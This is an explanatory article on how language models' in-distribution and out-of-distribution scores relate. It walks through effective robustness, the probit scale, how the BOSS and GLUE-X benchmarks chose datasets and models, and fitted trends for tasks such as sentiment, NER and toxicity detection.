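# How in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance relate across language tasks

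## Test scores on familiar and unfamiliar data, and how they are plotted

In-distribution (ID) performance is a model's score on test data from the same source as its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is its score on the same task with data from a different source. For example, a model trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative might get 90% right on new Amazon reviews but only 60% on tweets.

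A program's score on unfamiliar data usually matters more in practice than its score on familiar data, because the people who use it seldom write like the people who supplied its training data. It is also harder to get, because someone has to collect and label text from each new source. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) therefore want to know how well the score on familiar data predicts the score on unfamiliar data. For image classifiers the prediction is often very good, and the points for many models fall close to a straight line on a plot of the two scores. Plots for language tasks can also show straight lines, but others show bends, V-shapes, flat clouds or downward slopes.

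### Fine-tuning, and what counts as unfamiliar

Most of the models in these plots began as pretrained language models, such as BERT, T5 or DeBERTa. These are neural networks already trained on a huge amount of general text, mostly to predict missing words. Fine-tuning trains them further on a much smaller dataset in which every text comes with the right answer.

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the BOSS benchmark, fine-tuned T5 for sentiment analysis by adding the words "All in all, the sentiment was" and a blank after each review. Whatever the model puts in the blank is its prediction. Training compares that prediction with the correct label, adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) slightly to make the correct answer more likely, and moves on to the next batch of examples. One full pass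 through the dataset is an epoch, and fine-tuning often takes several. The parameters then stay fixed while the researchers score the model on an ID test set, made of held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and on one or more OOD test sets. One ID dataset and one OOD dataset for the same task make a dataset pair.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, call a situation out-of-distribution when the training and test data come from different probability distributions. Almost any two datasets meet this condition, because they differ somehow. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of change. The inputs can change, as when a model trained on film reviews is tested on tweets, which have different vocabulary and spelling. The frequency of the labels can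 also change, say from half the examples being positive to a tenth, which is called label shift. Both kinds can occur together.

"Unfamiliar" here is relative to the fine-tuning data only. A model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews may well have seen many tweets during pretraining.

One reason the two scores differ is that some cues predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In the sentence "I like this movie", an example from Yang and colleagues, the word "like" carries the opinion. If films happened to get good reviews in the training data, a model could do well by relying on "movie" instead. "Movie" would then be a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. On a dataset where films get bad reviews, relying on "movie" would produce errors.

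### Five tasks and two kinds of score

Five tasks supply most of the evidence.

Sentiment analysis is the task of identifying the opinion in a text. In BOSS the choices are negative, neutral and positive. For example, "The kettle leaked after two days" is negative.

Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a comment is abusive. For example, "Anyone who votes for her has the brain of a slug" is toxic, while "I think her tax plan is a mistake" is benign.

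Natural language inference (NLI) gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks how the second relates to the first. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field". The hypothesis "There are some animals outdoors" must be true if the premise is, so its label is entailment. "Pets are sitting" conflicts with the premise, so its label is contradiction. A hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick might or might not be true, so its label is neutral. Spurious features such as sentence length are a known problem in this task. In the data the survey describes, 60% of the entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model can improve its score by using short length as a cue for entailment.

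In named-entity recognition (NER), a model finds the names in a sentence and sorts them by type. In "Angela Merkel met managers from Siemens in Munich", it should mark Angela Merkel as a person, Siemens as an organisation and Munich as a location.

In extractive question answering, a model gets a passage and a question and must answer with a stretch of words from the passage. If the passage is "The company of engineer Gustave Eiffel built the tower for the 1889 World's Fair" and the question is "Whose company built the tower?", the answer is "Gustave Eiffel".

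For the first three tasks the usual score is accuracy, the percentage of test examples the model labels correctly. How good a given accuracy is depends on the number of labels, because random guessing gets about 50% with two equally common labels and about 33% with three.

Accuracy suits NER badly. Most words in a sentence belong to no name at all, so a model that never marked anything would still be right about most words. Researchers use F1 instead, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found:

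F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains ten names, and a model marks eight, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the percentage scale. Micro F1, which BOSS uses for NER and question answering, pools the counts over the whole test set before calculating F1. In question answering, F1 usually counts words. If the correct answer is "Gustave Eiffel" and the model answers "engineer Gustave Eiffel", precision is 2/3, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 0.8.

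Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model on MNLI, a large NLI dataset that covers both written and spoken English. The model scored 89.40% on MNLI and 87.32% on SNLI, whose premises are image captions. On ANLI, an adversarial dataset whose examples were written to fool models, it scored 36.19%, barely above guessing. The drop on OOD data can be small or large even for the same model and task, so an OOD score means little unless the reader knows which datasets the model was trained and tested on.

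### Building an ID-OOD plot

An ID-OOD plot shows each model as one point, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical axis. One point is not enough to show a relationship, so the standard method, which comes from work on images, uses many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same ID data while varying factors such as architecture, training-set size and random seed, then plotted each model's scores on an ID and an OOD test set.

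Here are five invented models, all fine-tuned on the same reviews and tested on the same tweets. Models A to D are ordinary, while E had a special treatment intended to improve its performance on unfamiliar text.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy the line predicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 44.8 | +0.2 |
| B | 70 | 52 | 51.6 | +0.4 |
| C | 80 | 57 | 58.4 | −1.4 |
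| D | 90 | 66 | 65.2 | +0.8 |
| E | 85 | 68 | 61.8 | +6.2 |

On the diagonal of the plot, the OOD score equals the ID score. All five models sit below it, as models usually do, but not always, because an OOD test can be easier than the ID one. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), a T5 model trained on NaturalQuestions, a question-answering dataset of real Google queries, scored 71.64 on it and 88.83 on SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. The difference was far larger for a model in the same study trained on news articles (NewsQA), which scored 21.78 on NewsQA and 87.92 on SQuAD. That 21.78 looks odd, since the SQuAD-trained model of Yuan and colleagues reached an F1 of 63.77 on their version of NewsQA. The scoring or the data format may account for much of the gap.

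The next thing to draw is the fitted line, the straight line that passes as close as possible to the ordinary models. For A to D it is

OOD = 4 + 0.68 × ID

The slope is 0.68, so one extra point of ID accuracy goes with about two thirds of a point of OOD accuracy. Because the slope is below 1, the line falls further below the diagonal as models improve. Model A loses 15 points on the tweets and model D loses 24, even though D is more accurate on both datasets.

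So the size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, make the point with two models, one that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher OOD accuracy and also the much larger drop. Their way out is to ask how a model compares with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect, and they name the answer effective robustness:

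effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy the fitted line predicts

For model E, the line predicts a score of 4 + 0.68 × 85 = 61.8. E scores 68, so its effective robustness is 6.2 points. Ordinary models have effective robustness near zero because the line is fit to their scores.

The line in this calculation must be fitted to the ordinary models alone. If E is included, it pulls the line up towards itself, and its effective robustness shrinks to about 4.3. All the models must also share one ID test set, which is why *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) uses the name "single-ID effective robustness". That test set is not in-distribution for a model with different training data, so the model's ID score is not comparable with the others'.

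Effective robustness also doesn't guarantee that a model performs well. A model that scored 60 on the reviews and 50 on the tweets would have an effective robustness of 5.2, but model D would still beat it by 16 points on the tweets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the raw change in OOD accuracy that a treatment causes.

### The probit scale

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so no sloping line through accuracies can continue indefinitely. A percentage axis also compresses differences near 100%. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them, yet both moves cover the same distance on the axis.

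The probit scale stretches the axis to fix this. It replaces an accuracy p, written as a fraction, by

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In plainer terms, Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z, and the probit runs this backwards, from the share to the point. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The step from 50% to 55% is now 0.13 long and the step from 90% to 95% is 0.36. Miller and colleagues found their linear trends substantially more precise on this scale. The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), does nearly the same job, and some papers use it instead.

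To calculate effective robustness, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) fits a line to the probit-scaled accuracies of the baseline models, then measures how far a model's actual accuracy exceeds the accuracy the line predicts. For model E, the predicted accuracy is 61.3% and the effective robustness is 6.7 points, compared with 6.2 before.

The choice of scale matters more when judging the shape of a trend. Suppose a set of models falls on a straight line on the probit scale, with every OOD value exactly 1 below the ID value. Converted back to percentages, ID accuracies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 correspond to OOD accuracies of 16, 23, 32, 44 and 61. The first ten points of ID improvement bring 7 points on the OOD data and the last ten bring 17, so the line bends upward on percentage axes. BOSS draws its plots on percentage axes, so a gentle upward bend in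 one of them could be a straight line on the probit scale. A sharp corner is harder to explain this way, and a fall is impossible to, because the probit keeps accuracies in the same order and so cannot turn a falling trend into a rising one.

### The patterns, and what they mean for choosing a model

The main shapes have these names:

- Linear: the OOD score rises in a straight line with the ID score (BOSS calls this Type I).
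- Bent: the OOD score rises slowly, then faster after a turning point (Type II).
- Saturating: the OOD score rises, then levels off while the ID score keeps rising.
- V-shaped: the OOD score first falls, then rises, as the ID score rises (Type III).
- Flat: the OOD score does not visibly depend on the ID score.
- Negative: the OOD score falls as the ID score rises.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) also lists another pattern, a vertical line, where models with nearly the same ID score have very different OOD scores. It cites an NLI example in which BERT models that differed only in their random seed scored alike on MNLI but varied widely on HANS, a test set for shortcuts such as word overlap between the two sentences.

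The pattern also depends on which models a plot includes. Teney and colleagues found downward slopes in their experiments on images of tumour tissue when they followed models across training epochs. When they plotted only the models trained for ten epochs, all in one panel, the points formed a vertical line.

How useful an ID score is for choosing a model depends on the pattern. People choosing among fifty models, or deciding at which epoch to stop training, often have no labelled OOD data and rely on ID scores. This works if the pattern is linear. On the invented line above, raising ID accuracy from 80 to 90 should raise accuracy on the tweets by about 7 points, and this can be predicted without labelling any tweets. If the pattern is flat, the model with the best ID score is no more likely than any other to do well on unfamiliar text. If it is negative, choosing by ID score tends to select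 the models that do worst on the new data, and Teney and colleagues warn that studies which select models this way will necessarily miss the best ones.

In the remaining patterns, the effect of an ID gain on OOD accuracy depends on the model's current ID accuracy. With a bend, the last few points of ID accuracy raise OOD accuracy far more than the early ones do, and with saturation they barely raise it. With a V, the same ten-point ID gain lowers OOD accuracy on one side of the turning point and raises it on the other, so the accuracy of a forecast depends on how well we know where the turning point is.

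## How BOSS and GLUE-X chose their datasets and models

For language tasks, most ID-OOD plots come from two benchmarks, BOSS and GLUE-X. Yuan and colleagues thought earlier studies had tested models on shifts that were too easy, so they looked for hard ones for BOSS. They plotted models at every stage of training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built GLUE-X from a popular collection of language tasks, adding test sets that mostly existed already, and plotted only finished models.

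### How BOSS picks a dataset pair

*ood nlp*, the code repository for BOSS, lists three principles for choosing datasets: the ID dataset should contain enough material to teach a model the task, the datasets for a task should come from diverse sources, and the OOD datasets should be hard. For each task, Yuan and colleagues collected candidate datasets and applied the principles in that order.

BOSS chose its ID datasets for size, variety and a full set of labels. In NLI, it ruled out BioNLI and DocNLI because they have only two labels, so a model trained on them could not learn to tell "neutral" from "contradiction". CB, with about 300 examples, and ContractNLI, with fewer than 10,000, were too small. ANLI and WANLI consist mainly of unusually difficult examples. That left SNLI and MNLI, and BOSS chose MNLI because it is more varied, covering ten genres.

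To check that the OOD candidates really differ from the ID dataset, they used SimCSE, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the texts in a dataset gives its centroid. The similarity of two datasets with centroids a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, times 100:

similarity = 100 × (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

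A score of 100 means the centroids point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The measure is crude because it captures the average topic and style of a dataset but not how the labels relate to the texts. Two sets of tweets on the same subjects would score close to 100 even if their annotators had used different definitions of hate speech.

Yuan and colleagues also applied the similarity criterion loosely. In question answering they dropped NaturalQuestions for being too similar to SQuAD, at 73.50, but in NER they kept CoNLL, which scores 73.76 against its ID dataset. They dropped SNLI at only 47.42 but kept WANLI (85.23), AdvCivil (95.17) and AdvQA (96.29). They considered the high similarity of these three reasonable because the datasets were built from the ID dataset to be difficult.

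The last step was to train a model on the ID dataset, test it on the remaining candidates and prefer those with the lowest scores. In toxicity detection, this eliminated Hate Speech, a collection of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, because the model still classified 80.43% of the posts correctly. In question answering, it eliminated SQuAD Shifts because the model scored 89.02 on it, even though it was the candidate least similar to SQuAD.

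### The sentiment example

For sentiment analysis, BOSS considered seven datasets: Amazon, DSC, DynaSent, IMDb, SemEval, SST and Yelp. DSC and IMDb contain only positive and negative texts, so a model trained on either could not learn the neutral label. BOSS chose Amazon as the ID dataset because it was large and covered 29 product categories.

Yuan and colleagues then cut the largest categories to 20,000 reviews each and removed all two- and four-star reviews. They labeled one-star reviews negative, three-star reviews neutral and five-star reviews positive, and sampled 10,000 training reviews per label. Removing the two- and four-star reviews makes the labels easier to tell apart than real opinions usually are, which probably raises the ID score.

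A T5 model trained on these reviews had the following accuracies:

| Test set | Text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (ID) | product reviews | 90.94 |
| IMDb | film reviews | 92.69 |
| SST | film reviews | 75.16 |
| SemEval | tweets | 49.90 |
| DynaSent | adversarial sentences | 47.38 |

The model did better on IMDb than on Amazon, so a study that used IMDb as its only unfamiliar dataset could have concluded that the model had no robustness problem. One likely reason for the higher score is that IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes the test easier. SST also consists of film reviews, but the model scored 17.5 points lower there. Yuan and colleagues kept SST, SemEval and DynaSent. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), DynaSent uses adversarial methods to produce examples that models trained on standard sentiment data might get wrong.

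### The fifteen pairs

The same procedure gave each of the five tasks one ID dataset and three OOD datasets. The scores come from ordinary fine-tuned models, T5 for four of the tasks and DeBERTa for NER. They are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1 scores for the last two.

| Task | ID dataset | ID score | OOD dataset | Text in the OOD dataset | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | 90.94 | DynaSent | adversarial sentences | 47.38 |
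| Sentiment | Amazon | 90.94 | SemEval | tweets | 49.90 |
| Sentiment | Amazon | 90.94 | SST | film reviews | 75.16 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | 87.15 | AdvCivil | comments with added typos and distracting sentences | 57.47 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | 87.15 | Implicit Hate | tweets | 63.77 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | 87.15 | ToxiGen | machine-generated statements | 68.83 |
| NLI | MNLI | 89.40 | ANLI | examples written to fool models | 36.19 |
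| NLI | MNLI | 89.40 | ContractNLI | legal contracts | 37.06 |
| NLI | MNLI | 89.40 | WANLI | examples written by a language model and human workers | 63.32 |
| NER | Few-NERD | 79.89 | CoNLL | Reuters news | 69.10 |
| NER | Few-NERD | 79.89 | E-NER | legal documents | 48.01 |
| NER | Few-NERD | 79.89 | WNUT | posts from YouTube, Twitter, StackExchange and Reddit | 45.45 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 93.14 | AdvQA | questions written to defeat models | 51.19 |
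| Question answering | SQuAD | 93.14 | NewsQA | CNN articles | 63.77 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 93.14 | SearchQA | quiz questions with search results | 37.47 |

The average drop is about 34 points, ranging from 11 for CoNLL to 56 for SearchQA. The datasets can differ in several ways at once. ContractNLI, for instance, uses legal vocabulary, and its premises are on average more than 80 times as long as MNLI's. For NER, BOSS had to map each dataset's entity types to those of Few-NERD, so "corporation" and "group" in WNUT both became "organisation". A model can lose points in NER simply because the datasets' annotators defined the categories differently.

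Some of these numbers are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Yuan and colleagues give the toxicity baseline twice, in one table that compares methods for improving robustness and in another that compares large language models, and the two don't agree:

| Table | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness methods | 87.15 | 57.47 | 63.77 | 68.83 |
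| Large language models | 88.63 | 50.67 | 62.29 | 65.74 |

BOSS describes the numbers in its second table as copies of those in the first, but the two sets differ by as much as nearly 7 points, on AdvCivil. The first set matches the scores used to select the datasets, so the second seems to be the wrong one, perhaps left over from another training run. In the table of robustness methods, the row for EDA, a method that adds altered copies of the training texts, repeats all four baseline toxicity scores to the second decimal. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match that closely, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.

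The size of the baseline model is also unclear, since Yuan and colleagues call it T5-large in some places and T5-base in others, with the same scores. These problems are in the June 2023 version. Yuan and colleagues still describe five tasks, 20 datasets and three typical relationships between ID and OOD performance in the abstracts of the October 2023 revision and the NeurIPS version.

### How BOSS gets models with different ID scores

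Plotting OOD against ID performance requires models with a wide range of ID scores, and well-trained models would cluster near the top of that range. Yuan and colleagues therefore varied four things, three of which effectively limit a model's performance.

- Model size. They used the small, base and large versions of T5 and DeBERTa.
- Training examples. They trained on K randomly chosen examples per label, for various values of K, and repeated each experiment five times. For question answering K was the total number of questions. For NER they made sure that each type of name occurred between K and 2K times.
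- Tunable parameters. Instead of adjusting the whole network, they froze it and trained only a small added part called an adapter. Question answering models reached high ID scores however small the adapter was, so there they switched to soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed in front of the input.
- Training time. They scored each model before training, after every tenth of the first epoch, and then after each full epoch.

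The last item supplies many early points. For example, a five-epoch run would give fifteen points, ten of them from before the end of the first epoch. The fifteen points are snapshots of a single network, so they are much less independent than points from fifteen separately trained models would be.

This approach covers a very wide range of performance, with the ID axis of one BOSS toxicity plot running from 10% to 90%. But models with the same low ID accuracy can be quite different. A model at 75% might be a large T5 trained for a tenth of an epoch, or a small T5 that has finished training and can do no better. If the large one has a higher OOD score, the fitted curve around 75% depends on how many models of each kind the researchers included. The curve could then bend because the mixture of models changes, even if no individual model's scores followed a bent path.

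Yuan and colleagues also report in the appendix that, because the points varied a lot, they checked them by hand and removed outliers "to make the fitting results clearer". This affects how far the fit can be trusted, and they don't state there what counted as an outlier or how many points they removed.

Removing a few outliers is common and is unlikely to create a clear downward slope where none exists. But it makes a trend look tighter than it is, and it can make a bend look sharper or hide a small group of models that behave differently. The risk is greater for bent and V-shaped fits than for straight ones, because a two-part line has two slopes and a turning point to adjust, and a person who already sees a V will tend to treat the points that don't fit it as outliers. A fixed rule, such as deleting anything beyond three standard deviations, would have avoided this. The repository includes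 the commands for generating the points, so other researchers could refit the curves with nothing removed.

### GLUE-X

GLUE is a collection of English language understanding tasks with a public leaderboard, where more than 20 models had already beaten the human baseline. GLUE-X keeps the GLUE training data for eight of the tasks and adds other test sets with the same kinds of labels. It leaves out the GLUE task WNLI because it had too little data. The following table shows the scores of ELECTRA-large, the model with the best ID and OOD averages.

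| Task | ID dataset | OOD datasets | ID score | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart | 97.25 | 94.67 |
| NLI | MNLI | MNLI-mismatched, SNLI, SICK | 89.29 | 76.94 |
| Whether a text answers a question | QNLI | NewsQA, reformatted | 93.65 | 80.44 |
| Entailment | RTE | SciTail, HANS | 88.45 | 78.74 |
| Paraphrase | MRPC | QQP, Twitter | 92.60 | 69.96 |
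| Paraphrase of questions | QQP | MRPC, Twitter | 89.84 | 77.24 |
| Sentence similarity | STS-B | SICK | 88.06 | 81.14 |
| Grammatical acceptability | CoLA | Grammar Test | 74.33 | 37.85 |

Yang and colleagues made Grammar Test from high-school English exams. They filled the blank in each multiple-choice question with the right answer to get an acceptable sentence and with a wrong answer to get an unacceptable one, such as "Yes, there isn't". CoLA scores are Matthews correlations, for which guessing gives about 0, so the 37.85 is not as bad as an accuracy of 37.85% would be. But it lowers the average, which mixes correlations and accuracies.

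Sources give different numbers of OOD datasets for GLUE-X. The paper (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives 15, while its abstract on Microsoft Research's website gives 13. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) gives 16, which is the number of pairs in the table. Those pairs use 14 different datasets, since SICK and Twitter each appear twice.

GLUE-X mentions 21 pretrained models, but its main results cover only 19: various sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, BART, T5, GPT-2 and ELECTRA, plus ALBERT and DistilBERT. The smallest has about 12 million parameters and the largest 774 million. The other two are presumably GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it tested separately by giving them examples in a prompt.

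For each of the 19 models and each task, GLUE-X tried several training settings, kept the version with the best ID score and tested it on the OOD data. Each model therefore contributes one point to each plot. Where a task has several OOD datasets, GLUE-X reports one combined OOD score. This can hide a pattern, because if a model's score rises on SciTail and falls on HANS, the combined score may hardly change.

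Every model did worse on the OOD data, with an average decay of 20.05%. This is a share of the ID score and not a number of percentage points. ELECTRA-large, for example, averages 89.18 on the ID data and 74.62 on the OOD data:

(89.18 − 74.62) / 89.18 = 16.3%

The same calculation for the fifteen BOSS pairs gives about 38%.

Yang and colleagues also paid people to label 1,000 examples from each OOD dataset, after showing them instructions and a few ID examples. The annotators averaged 87.10 on the ID data and 80.14 on the OOD data, a drop of about 8%. Some of the models' decay therefore probably comes from test sets that are harder or have more debatable labels, rather than from anything the models learned wrongly. These figures are provisional because Yang and colleagues were still revising the human scores for three of the eight tasks.

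### What the two designs can detect

GLUE-X compares finished models, which is closer to what someone choosing a model would do. But finished models have similar ID scores. On QQP, all 19 have ID scores between 88.63 and 90.59, while their OOD scores range from 64.79 to 77.24. A plot of these scores would not show a curve that bends at an ID accuracy of 70%, and noise in the ID scores could easily obscure a real trend.

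BOSS can reveal bends and turning points because its models cover most of the range of ID scores. But it combines two questions that a developer would want to keep apart, since the answers can differ: whether more training improves a model's OOD score, and whether a model with a better ID score is also the better choice for OOD data. GLUE-X has nine families of models, while BOSS uses only one per task, so BOSS's plots can't show whether a pattern would hold under a different pretraining method.

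The choice of datasets also limits the conclusions. BOSS includes a pair partly because a trained model did badly on it, so the right-hand end of the plot will be well below the diagonal. Pairs whose points run close to the diagonal had little chance of being included. If mild shifts usually produce straight lines, as much of the work on images would suggest, then this selection removes straight lines and makes the other patterns look more common than they are. Counts of the patterns in BOSS therefore describe hard shifts, and we can't use them to estimate how often a randomly chosen pair of datasets would produce a V.

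GLUE-X may err in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues criticise it for choosing datasets by popularity, without a systematic procedure. For example, it uses MNLI-mismatched as an OOD dataset for MNLI, which Yuan and colleagues had excluded as too similar to the rest of MNLI. For sentiment analysis, BOSS trains on Amazon reviews and tests on SST, while GLUE-X trains on SST-2 and tests on Amazon reviews. No pair of training and test datasets appears in both benchmarks, so differences between their patterns could come from the datasets as easily as from the models.

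## Straight-line patterns in sentiment, entity recognition and toxicity

Yuan and colleagues classify eight of their fifteen dataset pairs as linear: all three in sentiment analysis, all three in NER, and the two toxicity pairs from Civil Comments to Implicit Hate and to ToxiGen. They publish the plots but not the slopes, so the BOSS slopes given here are estimates from the final scores and the axis ranges.

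### Named-entity recognition

NER has the cleanest lines. As the DeBERTa models' F1 on Few-NERD rises from near 0 to near 80, their OOD scores climb steadily. All three lines stay below the diagonal. An untrained model finds almost no names in any dataset, so each line should start near the origin, and dividing the final OOD score by the final ID score gives a rough slope.

| OOD dataset | Final OOD score | Approximate slope | Gap at an ID score of 40 | Gap at an ID score of 80 |
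|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | 69.10 | 0.86 | 5 | 11 |
| E-NER | 48.01 | 0.60 | 16 | 32 |
| WNUT | 45.45 | 0.57 | 17 | 34 |

Yuan and colleagues rank the datasets in the same order. CoNLL is closest to the diagonal and WNUT is furthest from it, so they conclude that OOD performance is easiest to improve on CoNLL and hardest on WNUT. CoNLL's place is secure because it consists of edited news and Few-NERD already contains all four of its entity types. The order of the other two is less certain because only 2.6 points separate them, or 0.8 points with label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfident predictions.

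Because OOD scores rise in proportion to ID scores, BOSS infers that what a model learns about the task on one source must carry over to others, much as Miller and colleagues found for images. It also infers from the slopes, which are below 1, that the drop in performance under distribution shift grows as the model improves.

Whether the loss grows depends on how it is measured. On a line through the origin, the OOD score is a fixed share of the ID score. Models that score 40 and 80 on Few-NERD both lose about 43% of their score on WNUT, though the second loses twice as many points. GLUE-X measures decay as a percentage, so by its standard these models would be equally robust throughout training.

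The straightness is partly expected, because a straight line fits fairly well when scores start near 0 on both axes and finish high on both, even if the points wobble in between. But it isn't automatic, since Yuan and colleagues found bends in question answering, which also uses F1 and covers a similar range.

The lines may also depend more on DeBERTa than on the task. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, on the same data, and its F1 on Few-NERD was only 46.80. For a model with that ID score, the approximate DeBERTa lines predict 40 on CoNLL, 28 on E-NER and 27 on WNUT, but T5-3B scored 48.28, 56.63 and 34.97. Its score on E-NER, which consists of legal documents, is twice the prediction and higher than its own ID score. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one model and T5 has to write out its answers as text while DeBERTa labels each word.

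Even DeBERTa models with similar ID scores can have very different OOD scores. Focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to difficult examples, produced an ID score of 79.30 and a CoNLL score of 61.04, compared with 79.89 and 69.10 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Sentiment: one line or two?

Each of the three sentiment plots needs two lines to fit the models. The shallower one fits mainly T5-small models and starts at about 60% accuracy on Amazon. The steeper one fits T5-base and T5-large and starts at about 85%. Yuan and colleagues still call the pattern linear, because both lines slope upward.

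That can't be sufficient, since both halves of a bent pattern slope upward too. A shallow stretch followed by a steep one is how BOSS defines Type II. The only real difference is that in sentiment the two stretches come from different models, and this leaves two possible explanations:

- Each model size has its own straight line, and the lines for larger models are steeper.
- All sizes follow one bent curve, and T5-small never gets far enough to reach the steep part.

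Comparing T5-base and T5-large models at around 70% Amazon accuracy, from early in training or from very small training sets, with the T5-small line would distinguish a single bent curve from two separate lines. If they sit on the T5-small line, the curve is bent. But if the steeper line begins at 85%, the two groups overlap too little to make this comparison easily.

Part of the steepening could come from the percentage axes. Suppose the true relationship is a single straight line on the probit scale, passing through 36% on DynaSent at an Amazon accuracy of 60%, and 47% at 91%. (The 36% is invented, though it is close to the bottom of the plot's axis; the other point is roughly T5-large's real score.) In percentages, this line would have a slope of about 0.3 between 60% and 85%, and about 0.5 from there to 91%, so a person looking at the plot could easily draw two lines through it. A single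 line might therefore fit on the probit scale, unless the steeper line in BOSS is much more than 1.7 times as steep as the shallow one.

Larger models don't always do better on other datasets at a similar ID score. T5-3B is slightly less accurate than T5-large on Amazon, the ID dataset, at 90.63% against 90.94%. It scores 3.7 points higher on DynaSent and 1 point higher on SemEval, but 1 point lower on SST.

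On percentage axes, "bent" seems to describe the sentiment plots better than "linear", or at least as well. If the three sentiment pairs count as bent, BOSS has five linear pairs instead of eight, and linear is no longer its most common pattern.

### Toxicity: a line that crosses the diagonal

In toxicity detection, models with low accuracy on Civil Comments, the ID dataset, do better on the OOD datasets, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen. This advantage shrinks as ID accuracy rises and eventually reverses, so both lines start above the diagonal and end below it.

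These lines are also much flatter than the NER ones. The ID axis covers 10% to 90%, while the OOD axis covers only 40% to 65% for Implicit Hate and 45% to 70% for ToxiGen. A line that crosses the whole plot can rise at most 25 points OOD over 80 points ID, a slope of about 0.3. Lines with that slope through T5-large's final scores would cross the diagonal at an ID accuracy of roughly 54% for Implicit Hate and 61% for ToxiGen.

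Task knowledge therefore transfers only weakly here. A gain of ten points on Civil Comments brings a gain of about three points on the other datasets. Label shift probably accounts for part of the shape, including the accuracies at the left-hand end, which are far below guessing for a task with two labels. Slopes of 0.3 and 0.86 both count as Type I, but they would lead a developer to different decisions. Improving the ID score is a reasonable way to improve performance on new text when the slope is 0.86, but it is slow when the slope is 0.3, and labelling some of the new text would probably help more.

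### The line through GLUE-X's nineteen models

GLUE-X's averages give a slope above 1. Its weakest model, GPT-2, averages 79.30 on the ID data and 61.16 on the OOD data, and its strongest, ELECTRA-large, averages 89.18 and 74.62. The slope between the two is

(74.62 − 61.16) / (89.18 − 79.30) = 1.36

and the gap shrinks from 18.1 points to 14.6. In BOSS, better models lose more points on unfamiliar data. Here they lose fewer.

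Two extreme models make a poor estimate of a slope, and Yang and colleagues publish the scores of all nineteen. The least-squares line through them is

OOD = 1.20 × ID − 33.2

with an R² of 0.93, meaning that the line accounts for 93% of the variation in the OOD averages. For comparison, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), a study of neural networks under distribution shift, treats an R² of at least 0.95 as a strong linear correlation and 0.75 or less as a weak one. GLUE-X's line is nearly strong by this standard, even though its models span only ten points of ID score. Along the fitted line the gap between ID and OOD scores narrows by about 2 points, where the two extreme models suggested 3.6.

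The 95% confidence interval for the slope is about 1.03 to 1.36, which only just excludes 1. The interval should be wider, because the calculation treats T5-small, T5-base and T5-large as unrelated models.

The gap also narrows without CoLA, whose correlation scores could have distorted the slope because the other tasks use a different kind of score. Leaving CoLA out raises the slope to 1.35 and R² to 0.96.

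### Task by task

Averages can hide differences between tasks, so here are the same fits for six of the eight individually. The two paraphrase tasks, MRPC and QQP, are missing because Yang and colleagues found their linear correlations extremely weak.

| Task | ID scores of the 19 models | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 82.28 to 88.06 | 2.38 | 0.89 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.94 to 97.25 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
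| QNLI (whether a text answers a question) | 88.69 to 94.34 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| MNLI (inference) | 81.93 to 89.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| RTE (entailment) | 65.34 to 89.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 43.88 to 74.33 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

STS-B and QNLI both show clear linear trends, and Yang and colleagues single them out for this. But MNLI has the highest R², and RTE's R² is higher than QNLI's.

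Each extra point on STS-B, the in-distribution dataset, goes with more than two extra points on SICK, the out-of-distribution dataset. DistilBERT therefore loses 16 points going from STS-B to SICK, while ELECTRA-large loses 7.

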